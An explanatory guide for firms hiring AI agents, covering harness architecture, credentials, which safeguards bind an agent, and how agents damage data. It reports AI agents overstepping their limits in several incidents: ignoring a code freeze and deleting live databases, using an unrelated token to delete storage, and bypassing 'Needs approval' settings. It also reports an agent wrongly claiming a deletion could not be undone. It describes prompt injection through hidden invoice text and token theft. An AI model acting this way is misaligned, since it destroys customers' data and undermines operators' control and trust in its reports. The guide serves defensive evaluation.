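# Hiring an AI agent: whether the customer's safeguards bind it, and how to find its limits before deployment

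## What a hired AI agent is and who runs each part

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it choose and carry out actions in other computer systems. It can enter an invoice in a ledger, refund a customer or change program code, whereas a chatbot only writes an answer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agent products, cites a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

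Many companies rent an agent instead of building one. The vendor rents out the agent, the customer hires it, and a third company, the model provider, often supplies the model inside. The customer gives the agent access to its own data and systems, while much of the agent's software may run on computers the customer doesn't own. So before asking whether the agent is any good, the customer needs to know who holds the agent's passwords, who can read the record of its work, and who can switch it off.

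### An invented example

In this invented example, a building-supplies wholesaler hires an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices. The wholesaler receives 4,000 invoices a month, or about 190 per working day. They average $1,200 each and total $4.8 million a month. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, the wholesaler's own record of what it ordered and at what price. It also updates supplier records, for example when a supplier moves or changes banks. Finally, it prepares payments by filling in the payee, bank account and amount, but sending the money is a separate step.

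### What happens when the agent does a task

Suppose a timber supplier emails an invoice for $1,260 and the purchase order says $1,200. Roughly the following happens:

1. An instruction arrives. A clerk may type it, or the new email may trigger it automatically.
2. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends the model the instruction, the text of the invoice, some standing rules and a list of the actions available.
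3. The model replies with a choice of action, such as looking up the purchase order.
4. The harness sends that request to the accounting system, together with a credential: a password, key or token that lets its holder act there.
5. The accounting system checks the credential, then either does what the request asks or refuses, and sends back an answer.
6. The harness passes the answer to the model, which chooses the next action. The loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished or needs help, or until something stops it.

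The model never touches the accounting system. It produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions.

Much of what an agent does depends on how its model responds when another system rejects its input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of an agent filing travel receipts. The expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, and the agent, which does not know the cap, might pause to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again. Microsoft sells an invoice agent, Payables Agent, that works through the screens of an accounting program much as a human user would. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview*, it can read the error messages on the screen and adjust its entries to get past them. Microsoft did not write out those steps in advance. This ability is useful when the error is a wrongly formatted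 date, but less useful when the error is meant to stop someone from proceeding.

OpenAI, which itself sells agents, gives an example in its August 2026 guide *Agent security in the enterprise*. An invoice agent notices that the firm's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The payee may be on the permitted list and the amount within the limit. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new contract and ask someone. Conventional software would stop, because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing is part of the job, and every component it uses would let the payment through.

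### The parts

An agent's performance depends on its harness as well as its model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, cites an early experiment with GPT-3.5, a now outdated model. It scored 48.1% on a set of short programming problems when it answered once, and 95.1% when software around it let it work in repeated rounds. The second score was better than the stronger GPT-4 achieved in a single attempt. Liu also cites WildClawBench, a newer test in which changing the harness while keeping the tasks and files the same affected the results. Liu concludes that evaluating the model alone does not evaluate the agent. The model's name therefore identifies only part of what the wholesaler is hiring, and a vendor that rewrites the harness has in effect supplied a different agent.

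Tools are the actions the harness offers the model, such as searching the mailbox, reading a purchase order or editing a supplier record. A connector is software that links the harness to an outside system and makes that system's tools available. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created and later gave to the Linux Foundation. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found support for MCP in 20 of the 30 products they studied. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported that its main developer kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month.

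An MCP request is short. The project's sample names a tool (search), an argument (the word "otters") and the software making the call. At the wholesaler, the tool might be "get purchase order" and the argument an order number. In the July version, the tool's name also appears outside the request body, so a checkpoint in front of the customer's systems can refuse a call without reading the body. A tool can also respond that it needs something first, such as confirmation before it deletes data, and the calling software then repeats the request with the reply attached. A customer may want to check whether a person gives that reply, since it reaches the tool through the vendor's software.

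Connecting a system to an agent usually gives the agent more access than the job needs. A connector to the wholesaler's accounting system might let the agent read, edit and delete records through the same link. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector write as well, and advises customers to keep any new action switched off until someone has reviewed it.

The credential determines which of the agent's actions the accounting system will accept and whose name the system records for them. If the agent uses a clerk's login, its mistakes will look like the clerk's. Microsoft gives Payables Agent its own user identity, according to the company's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, and the customer's administrator chooses its permissions. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials, each limited to one task and one system, over permanent or shared passwords.

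The last part is the place where the agent runs, which may be a laptop, a server or a sandbox (a computing space with limited access to anything outside it). The harness does not isolate the agent. OpenAI states that isolation depends on the surrounding environment, so a harness running on an ordinary office server may be able to reach whatever that server can reach.

Vendors do not use these words consistently. In Anthropic's April explanation, "harness" means the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while OpenAI uses it for the software layer that connects the model to its tools. "Environment" is even less consistent. Liu uses it for the files and databases the agent works on, but in Anthropic's product documents it means the place where the agent's sessions run. A customer comparing two vendors should ask both which computer each piece is on.

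### The companies involved

Sometimes one company fills several roles. Microsoft is the vendor of Payables Agent, makes the accounting program the agent works in, and runs the service that gives it access to OpenAI's models. More often, different companies fill these roles. Apart from the big AI companies and the Chinese developers, most of the firms that Staufer and colleagues studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, builds its Breeze agents only on OpenAI models, and its customers then configure the agents. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product in which neither side can fully see what the other contributed, since HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model.

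A vendor may run its agents on another company's service. Notion, a workplace software company, runs its Custom Agents on an Anthropic service that supplies both the harness and the model, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). A firm that hires an agent from Notion therefore relies on records held in Anthropic's systems, and would presumably have to ask Notion for them.

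Some customers also hire an integrator, a consultancy or IT firm that connects the agent to the customer's systems and may go on to operate it. *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Mayer Brown, compares this with two other options. A company can buy the tools and do the work itself, which gives it control but limits it to what its own staff can manage. It can also hand a whole business process to a service provider that uses agents, giving up some control in exchange for a promised result. Legal responsibility does not simply follow from who runs the computers.

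Products sold for much the same job differ widely in how much they do without a person. Microsoft's agent drafts invoices, which a person must approve before they take effect. Bacudo (2026), in *Payouts.com launches AI agents for finance operations*, describes Payouts.com's Digital Employee agents, which read invoices, match them to purchase orders, execute payouts, and ask a person when a decision falls outside preset limits. Bramwell (2026), in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*, reports an October pilot by BILL, Visa and Billtrust in which agents start and complete payments of approved invoices on suppliers' payment sites.

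The product's documented limits matter too. As of June 2026, Microsoft listed purchase-order matching among the things Payables Agent could not do, and capped the agent at 100 emails a day. The wholesaler wants purchase-order matching, and with one invoice per email it would exceed the cap by lunchtime.

### Who runs the agent

There are three basic arrangements. OpenAI's guide describes them from the seller's point of view, so a customer should check the guide's division of duties against the contract.

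| | Run by the customer | Run by the vendor | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the work happens | Harness and tools on the customer's machines | Harness and tools in the vendor's cloud | Harness in the vendor's cloud, some or all tools on the customer's machines |
| Who holds the credentials | The customer | The vendor stores or brokers what the customer grants | The customer for systems its own machines reach, the vendor for any it reaches directly |
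| Who can see the logs | The customer; the model provider sees what the harness sends it | The vendor; the customer sees what the vendor makes available | Each side sees its own part, and tool results reach both |
| Who can stop the work | The customer | The vendor, and the customer through the vendor's controls or by closing the agent's account | Either side, at its own end |

Running the agent in-house gives the customer the most direct control, but some data still leaves the customer's network. In the version OpenAI describes, the model provider still runs the model, so the harness sends the provider the text of an invoice and the accounting system's responses whenever it requests the next step. The customer has to secure and maintain everything else.

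When the vendor runs the agent, the main worry about credentials is that the agent will leak them. Someone could use prompt injection, such as hiding text in an invoice that tells the model to reveal any password it can find. In Anthropic's hosted service, credentials stay in a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate program fetches them only when a call needs them. Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment* describes tokens that give access only to the folders named in the agent's settings. Neither measure helps if the customer grants the agent too much access. OpenAI leaves the customer to decide who may use the agent, which data it may reach, what authority it has and when a person must approve.

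The quality of the logs depends on the vendor. Anthropic's service keeps a history of every model call, tool call and result. The business using the service can retrieve all of it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Microsoft shows users a timeline of each step its agent took, but stores the underlying prompts and responses for only 20 days. Its support staff will therefore be unable to review them if a supplier complains six weeks after a bad entry.

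Products also differ in how their agents can be stopped. Microsoft lets users halt a task at any point and lets administrators disable the agent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent in 20 of the 30 products they studied, but none in four products whose agents could act on their own. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent at once.

The mixed arrangement is newer, at least as a packaged product. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had begun offering it, a month after OpenAI added local execution to its own developer kit. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes how it works. The customer runs a program called a worker, which collects jobs from a queue at Anthropic. The model runs at Anthropic and requests actions, which the worker carries out on the customer's machines. Files and network traffic stay with the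 customer, but the worker sends whatever a tool returns to Anthropic, because the model needs it to choose the next action.

Control is divided the same way. Anthropic's *Security model* makes the customer responsible for the worker's key, its network access and the permissions its tools run with. Anthropic cannot tell that a key has leaked, and cannot see what the worker does with the material it receives. If the customer revokes the key, the worker loses access to the queue at its next call. While the worker is off, new jobs wait in the queue instead of failing, so a customer that shuts it down in an emergency should clear the queue before restarting it.

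Under any of these arrangements, stopping an agent and removing its access are separate operations. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

The wholesaler chooses an agent that the vendor runs. The wholesaler creates a separate account for the agent in its accounting system, and the vendor stores the credential for that account. Because the vendor runs the agent, the wholesaler controls the account but not the harness, which affects which of its safeguards will bind the agent. If supplier records start changing oddly on a Friday evening, someone at the wholesaler has to press stop in the vendor's console and disable the account, and needs the rights to do both.

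## Which of the customer's safeguards bind a hired agent

A safeguard binds a hired agent when a system outside the agent enforces it on the path the agent uses. If the wholesaler's accounting system blocks the agent's account from deleting suppliers, the agent can't delete one through that account, whatever the model outputs and however the vendor has written its harness. The customer's other safeguards depend on the model complying or on the vendor's software working as described.

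Security people call a limit that holds whether or not the agent follows it an enforced control, and one that holds only if the agent follows it an advisory control. OpenAI advises against relying on an advisory control alone for anything that must not happen automatically. It also recommends putting each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a cap on payments belongs in the payment system.

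The requirement that a safeguard be "on the path the agent actually uses" causes the most trouble. An "Are you sure?" box in the accounting program may stop a clerk, but it won't stop an agent that sends requests through the program's API, the interface for other software.

A customer can easily test a safeguard without involving the model. A member of staff logs in with the agent's permissions and tries the forbidden action on a dummy record. If the action succeeds, only the agent's good behaviour was preventing it.

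### Written policies and instructions

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manual requires a clerk to phone a supplier before changing its bank details. A clerk who skips the call risks her job. The rule can affect the agent only if someone copies it into the agent's instructions, and even then it is just one piece of the text that influences what the agent does.

Model providers train their models to rank the instructions they receive, and OpenAI publishes its ranking in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority, in letter and spirit. UCSF's guide, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. The developer is the company that builds a product on the model, here the vendor. The user is whoever gives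 the agent its work, such as the wholesaler's clerk. Neither can override rules at the root and system levels. Within those rules, under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should obey developers and users except in specific categories of harmful request.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar ranking: Anthropic first, then "operators" (companies building on the model), then users. The ranking is a rough guide to how much trust each deserves, and users have some protections that an operator can't remove. Both companies want the model to treat text in documents and tool results as information, not instructions. An invoice marked "pay this today" should have no authority of its own.

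So the customer may rank third, even though it pays for the agent. Suppose the vendor's standing instructions tell the agent to finish each invoice without unnecessary questions, and the wholesaler's clerk has told it to ask about every new bank account. The agent would tend to follow the vendor, whose instructions the wholesaler probably can't see. Some products copy the customer's rules into the vendor's instructions, which gives them the vendor's rank. The customer should ask where its own rules go, and whether the vendor has standing instructions about pausing, asking or retrying.

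The ranking is advisory too. It describes which text the model should follow, and the model can still get it wrong.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent for building software did not follow an instruction to stop work. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying the agent out. Fortune reported from his posts that the project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nobody was to change the live system. The agent ran commands anyway and deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the deletion back, but he recovered the data.

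No system blocked the agent's commands, so the freeze depended on the agent obeying it. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and live operation. An agent with the access it needed for ordinary development could therefore also change the live data. Heise adds that the application was only a demo, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

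Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation of development and live databases, rather than a sterner instruction to the agent. The Stack quotes him as saying the change was meant "to prevent this categorically". SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that, under the new arrangement, the agent can reach only the development database by default. An agent with no route to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets a freeze. A customer should still ask who can change the default.

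A quick way to check whether a written rule binds the agent is to name the system that would block a violation. If nobody can name one, the rule is advisory.

### Permission settings in the vendor's product

Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which users could discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. Settings in a vendor's product are harder to classify than written rules, because different mechanisms can look the same to the customer. A switch marked "ask first" may be ordinary code that makes the harness wait for a click, or it may call a second model to determine whether a click is necessary.

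Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested the permission settings in five commercial products from Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly in late May and early June 2026. They gave each product limited access to a test email account or a folder, where the product allowed this. They then chose a permission setting, asked for a task it should govern, and repeated the task from a fresh start under the other settings.

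Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each action: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude's request to the mail tool carried a tag marking it as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

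Michael and Roesner conclude that a model sometimes decided, without telling the user, whether approval was needed. The only way they found to turn this off was to withdraw access to the tool. An unsent draft matters little, but the payments that the invoice agent prepares are also a kind of draft. The researchers could observe these products only from the outside, and Anthropic may have changed the behaviour since. They report no similar failure of "Blocked", so a customer that can do without an action is better off blocking it than setting it to ask for approval.

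The other products had different gaps:

- In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, users could not withdraw a folder permission once they had granted it. A new session started without the permission, but an old session kept it if someone reopened it.
- In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, automatic review by a model was a visible option and off by default. Once on, it covered every tool in the session.
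- ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action under a permission setting, with no way to grant approval in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. It opened Gmail freely, although the ordinary chat needed permission to do so.

The two ChatGPT results are the most useful for a buyer because they show that a restriction in the first mode did not carry over to the second, even though one company sold both under the same name.

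Even a setting made of ordinary code can fail. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, has a Plan Mode that is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until a person approves. In December 2025, an agent deleted files after its user had told it not to run anything, and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in how the mode enforced its limits. Jer Crane, a Cursor customer, includes the case in a list of earlier failures in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

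To check a setting, the wholesaler can block a harmless action, ask the agent to do it anyway, and look in the accounting system's own log for the request. If a request arrived, the setting isn't working. The result applies only to the version of the vendor's software that was tested, so the wholesaler needs to repeat the check after each update.

### Account permissions

Account permissions are usually the strongest safeguard a customer has. The accounting system checks every request that arrives under the agent's account, and neither the model nor the vendor's harness can change the result. The agent can get around the permissions by using a different credential or by taking a route into the system that has weaker rules, and at Crane's own company it did both.

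Crane's company, PocketOS, makes the software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and vehicles. Its agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the events took place on Friday 24 April 2026, although some news reports give the Saturday. Crane published this sequence the next day:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that didn't match.
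2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent Railway one delete request. Railway's API accepted the token, asked for no confirmation and removed the volume, which held the live database. This took nine seconds.
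5. The backups that PocketOS relied on were in the same volume and went with it. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

The agent was working under written rules from both Cursor and PocketOS. One prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover what the agent did. Most employees would still have understood its purpose. Crane emphasizes a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. That text deserves some caution because the model wrote it afterwards in answer to an accusing question, and it doesn't record why the agent acted. The delete request and the token's permissions are better evidence.

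Railway's reply came from an employee, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API accepted it. Crane had written that every Railway token carried full powers, but Abdelwahab says customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make these options obvious. On either account, the customer needs to find out what a token can do before saving it anywhere.

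Railway's reply also disclosed that customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while a deletion through the older API route took effect at once. The agent didn't use the dashboard, so this safeguard didn't apply to it. Railway's staff knew of the difference. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway support thread, concerns a customer who had deleted a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS lost its own. In the thread, an employee explained that the recovery window covered only the dashboard.

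PocketOS got its data back. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while PocketOS ran on the three-month-old copy. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still hadn't told him whether recovery was possible. Railway later attributed much of the delay to a support engineer who thought a colleague already had the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). Railway also kept separate backups offsite, and its chief executive said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane announced the recovery on 27 April (reproduced in Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). Deletions through the API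 now also wait 48 hours (Railway, 2026, *Undoable volume deletes*).

A vendor-hosted agent can't search a customer's laptops for tokens, which removes one of the routes in this story. But it can read whatever the customer connects to it, and people put passwords in emails. The wholesaler's agent reads a mailbox of supplier emails. If an old one contains the login for a supplier's portal, the agent has that login. It can use the login if the vendor's harness lets it reach the portal.

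The quick check has two parts. First, someone lists every account and token the vendor holds, plus any left in connected mailboxes and folders. Second, they use the agent's permissions to try a forbidden deletion, both on the screen and through the API. PocketOS would have failed the first part. Railway's dashboard would have passed the second, so the API needs to be tested separately.

### Network and data-loss controls

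A firewall controls which connections may enter or leave a company's network, and data-loss software scans outgoing emails and uploads for material such as bank details. Data handled by a vendor-hosted agent often doesn't pass through either one. If the wholesaler's accounting system is a cloud service, for example, supplier records travel from the accounting provider's computers to the agent vendor's without crossing the wholesaler's office network.

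The remaining safeguard is a restriction in the accounting system itself on where a credential may be used from. The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 showed how much this restriction can help. Drift was an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. To pass on enquiries and support requests, it needed access to its customers' other systems, above all Salesforce, where many firms keep their sales and support records. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held the tokens that gave this access. Although no agent misbehaved, the case is relevant because the wholesaler's vendor will hold the wholesaler's credential in the same way.

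Between March and June, the thieves had access to the vendor Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. From there they reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that they used those tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August to copy data out of many companies' Salesforce accounts. The tokens were valid, so the thieves did not need a flaw in Salesforce. According to The Record, Larsen, an analyst at Google, knew of at least 700 victims.

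Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a timeline accurate to the second. The thieves first logged in on the evening of 12 August and spent parts of the next few days counting records and learning how the support system worked. On 17 August they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, three days after the copying. Its notice that day asked customers to reconnect the application but did not mention any theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 23 August Cloudflare learned that it was a victim. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests.

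Okta, which sells login and identity software, also used Drift, and the thieves tried to use one of Okta's tokens. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attempt failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Okta has a commercial interest in this lesson, but the restriction is a Salesforce feature. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) adds that the restriction worked again that autumn, when thieves took tokens from another software vendor, Gainsight. Drift's vendor and Gainsight had both made their address ranges available before the attacks, so other customers could have set the same restriction.

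An address restriction stops a thief who tries to use the agent's credential from an unapproved address. It does not stop the agent itself, whose requests come from approved addresses, or a thief working from inside the vendor's systems. The restriction is weaker still if the vendor runs many customers' agents from shared addresses. Okta also recommends tying each token to the software that received it, so that a copy won't work elsewhere.

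Okta also warns that the restrictions a company sets at its identity provider, the service through which staff log in to the company's applications, don't apply to anyone who connects to an application directly. A wholesaler that requires a trusted laptop and a phone code for every staff login may find that the agent can connect with a token and without either of them.

The wholesaler can find out most of this with two quick checks. Before handing over the agent's credential, the wholesaler tries it from an office computer, and the accounting system should reject it. The wholesaler then has the agent read a dummy supplier record containing a made-up bank account that its data-loss software should recognise. If the software raises no alert, the data probably bypassed it.

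### Human approval

Approval binds an agent when the system that carries out the action blocks it until a person approves it from an account the agent can't use. An approval button in the vendor's product is weaker, because the vendor's software sends the request with a credential that would have worked without the click. The accounting system can't detect whether anyone clicked, so the approval is only a permission setting of the kind that Michael and Roesner tested. Crane's first demand after the deletion was a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself.

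What the person approves also matters. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the record it touches and the destination. Suppose the invoice agent changes a timber supplier's bank account on Monday and prepares a payment to that supplier on Thursday. The finance manager sees a familiar name and a plausible amount, and approves the payment. The harmful step was the account change, which didn't require approval. Similarly, requiring approval before the agent sends a message doesn't prevent it from reading confidential records beforehand.

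Approving 190 invoices per working day takes more than three hours at one minute each. Michael and Roesner cite earlier research in which people who faced too many prompts granted more than they should. Even an approval step that the agent can't bypass can therefore let nearly everything through if a tired reviewer keeps approving requests.

A quick check is to prepare a dummy payment with the agent's permissions and then try to release it with the same permissions. The system that sends the money should refuse.

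### Logging

A log doesn't stop anything. It can tell the customer what happened, provided that the agent can't alter it and that someone looks.

Logs helped Cloudflare reconstruct the theft of its data but did not help it stop the theft. The thieves deleted the record of the export job 24 seconds after the copying finished, but Cloudflare still rebuilt the whole attack from other logs. It did so only after Salesforce and Salesloft warned it, six days after the copying, although the logs already contained several days of unusual activity under a valid credential. Cloudflare now recommends alerts for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places, and admits that logs of traffic between two outside companies are difficult to obtain.

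An alert that automatically disables the agent's account is closer to an enforced control, but it acts only after something has gone wrong. That may be too late, as PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds.

The vendor's log and the log in the customer's accounting system record different things. The vendor's log may show which instruction led to a change, which the accounting system can't record. The accounting system's log shows what changed, and the vendor's software can't edit it unless the customer has granted that right. To check, someone can pick an invoice from the day before, find the entry under the agent's name in the accounting system's log, and confirm that the agent's account can't change or delete it.

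### Whether better models make this unnecessary

A reasonable objection to this suspicion is that clear instructions may be enough, without tight controls, if the agent nearly always follows them. Replit's failure dates from July 2025 and PocketOS's from April 2026, and newer models follow instructions more reliably than the ones involved. OpenAI also observes that controls that get in the way of legitimate work push people towards tools with less oversight.

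Crane expected AI vendors to tell him that he should have used a better model, and answered in advance that he had been running the best one on sale. According to Chandler, Opus 4.6 had been Anthropic's flagship until the middle of that month. Models have improved since, so this doesn't refute the objection, but customers have always been able to say that earlier failures involved older models.

Better compliance makes failures less frequent. Suppose that, on one invoice in 1,000, the agent ignores the rule about phoning suppliers. The wholesaler receives 48,000 invoices a year, so it should expect about 48 lapses. At one in 10,000, it should expect about five. That reduction might justify fewer approvals on routine work.

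A more obedient model can still do as much damage in a single lapse. OpenAI calls this the maximum completed effect, the most serious outcome the agent can bring about before someone or something else must decide. If an agent enters the wrong bank account for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier can be redirected, and the accounting system's permissions determine whether the agent can make that change alone. A more obedient model also wouldn't have helped the Drift customers, because their data was taken with a stolen token. And a model that obeys a ranking in which the vendor comes before the customer isn't quite obeying the customer.

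Good compliance matters most where no system can be set up to enforce the limit, as with the lapsing subscription in OpenAI's example. An accounting system can cap an amount or block a payee, but it can't easily tell a renewal from an ordinary bill. The customer then relies on the model's judgement and on whoever has to approve the payment, so a better model is worth paying for.

### The invoice agent's safeguards

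At the wholesaler, the finance manager releases payments on the bank's website, where the agent has no login. The agent's account in the accounting system can edit supplier records, because updating them is part of its job, but can't delete them.

| Safeguard | What enforces it | Does it bind the agent? | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manual: phone the supplier before changing bank details | The model, if the rule is in its instructions | No | Change a dummy supplier's bank details with the agent's permissions |
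| Instruction to make no entries after the month closes | The model, or the accounting system if someone locks the month | Only if someone locks the month | Try to post an entry to a closed month |
| Vendor's console: supplier edits set to "ask first" | The vendor's software, possibly with a model deciding | Only while that software applies it | Request an edit, decline to approve it, and look for it in the accounting log |
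| Agent's account cannot delete suppliers | The accounting system | Yes, for every request under that account | Try a deletion on the screen and through the API |
| Office firewall and data-loss software | The wholesaler's own network | No, because the agent's traffic goes elsewhere | Have the agent read a dummy record and look for an alert |
| Agent's credential works only from the vendor's addresses | The accounting system | No, but it stops a thief who connects from elsewhere | Try the credential from an office computer |
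| Finance manager releases each payment | The bank | Yes for sending money, no for changing the account it goes to | Confirm that no credential the agent can reach opens the bank's website |
| Vendor's timeline of the agent's steps | The vendor's software | No, it only records | Compare one day's entries with the accounting log |
| Accounting system's own log | The accounting system | No, it only records | Find yesterday's entries under the agent's name and try to delete one |

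## How agents damage data and business systems

An agent with a valid login can damage a customer's data in five ways. It can delete records, overwrite them, make wrong changes that look like normal work, pass data to someone who shouldn't have it, or perform an action twice or on the wrong target. A permission that prevents one of these often still allows the others. The wholesaler's agent, for example, can't delete a supplier, but it can replace almost everything in the supplier's record.

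### Deletion

An agent can delete the wrong data with a valid command if it misunderstands what the command covers. This happened in February 2026 to DataTalks.Club, which runs online data engineering courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev ran his systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and managed them with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure. Terraform relies on a state file, which lists what it has built. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

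1. Grigorev wanted to move a second website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep it separate from the course platform, but he put both under one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no list of what existed, Terraform started building everything again. He noticed the long list of new items and stopped it.
3. He asked the agent to find and remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it, so that it could compare the two.
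4. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform.
5. The agent then proposed using Terraform's destroy command, as "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one. Grigorev let it run. The command removed the live database, the servers and the network, and the automatic backups went with them.

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the data was lost only because a person also let the destroy command run, using an account that could delete the backups along with the database. Grigorev blames himself, partly because he had never fully tested restoring from his backups.

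AWS support found a copy that he couldn't see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1.9 million rows of course answers. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) point out in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that a layer the agent couldn't reach saved the data, as at Replit and PocketOS.

Agents can also delete data after losing an instruction during a long job. When a session grows too long for the model, the harness replaces the early part with a summary, which can omit the instruction. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which an OpenClaw personal assistant lost its user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them, and then deleted more than 200 emails.

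A clerk at the wholesaler might ask the agent to remove duplicate invoices, and the agent might mistake two separate deliveries of the same timber for one.

### Overwriting and silent corruption

Overwriting replaces a record's contents but leaves the record in place, so counting the records won't reveal the damage. It often happens when an agent rewrites a whole file or record to change one part. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that replaced working code with placeholders, emptied files, or replaced real data with generated data. When correcting a supplier's phone number, the invoice agent might resubmit the entire record and accidentally restore the details of a bank account the supplier closed last year.

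Silent corruption is harder to notice because the agent's wrong change raises no error and looks like normal work. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) gives two examples from an office agent called WorkBuddy. In a spreadsheet, it replaced a formula for an average with the correct number, which would not update when the underlying figures changed. In a document, it correctly moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance but dropped the condition that the invoice be compliant. Someone who checked only the number and the deadline would have approved both edits.

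In the earlier example, a timber supplier billed $1,260 against a purchase order for $1,200. If the agent's account can edit purchase orders, it might clear the mismatch by changing the order to $1,260. The two documents then match, the payment goes through, and the wholesaler has lost the evidence that it was overcharged.

### Disclosure

An agent that can read private data and write where outsiders can look can leak that data, even without an attacker. Wang, Alam and colleagues include cases in which coding agents posted internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. An attacker can also cause a leak through prompt injection. Of the 76 prompt injection attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, 44 disclosed data.

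If an agent discloses a password or other confidential information, the customer can't undo the damage the way it can restore a deleted file from a backup. For example, a supplier might email to ask why the wholesaler is ordering less, and the agent might reply with a spreadsheet of rival suppliers' prices.

### Repeated and misdirected actions

Agents usually repeat actions because information is missing. If the accounting system records an entry but its confirmation gets lost, the harness reports an error and the model tries again. The system then has two entries, each from a valid request. DataTalks.Club had this problem before it lost anything. Terraform didn't have its state file, so it began to build a second copy of a platform that was already running. Neither Wang, Alam and colleagues nor Zhong and colleagues have a category for such errors, so their figures give little idea of how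 common repeated actions are. The invoice agent could make the same mistake without any technical fault, by preparing a second payment when a supplier sends a reminder with a new copy of the invoice.

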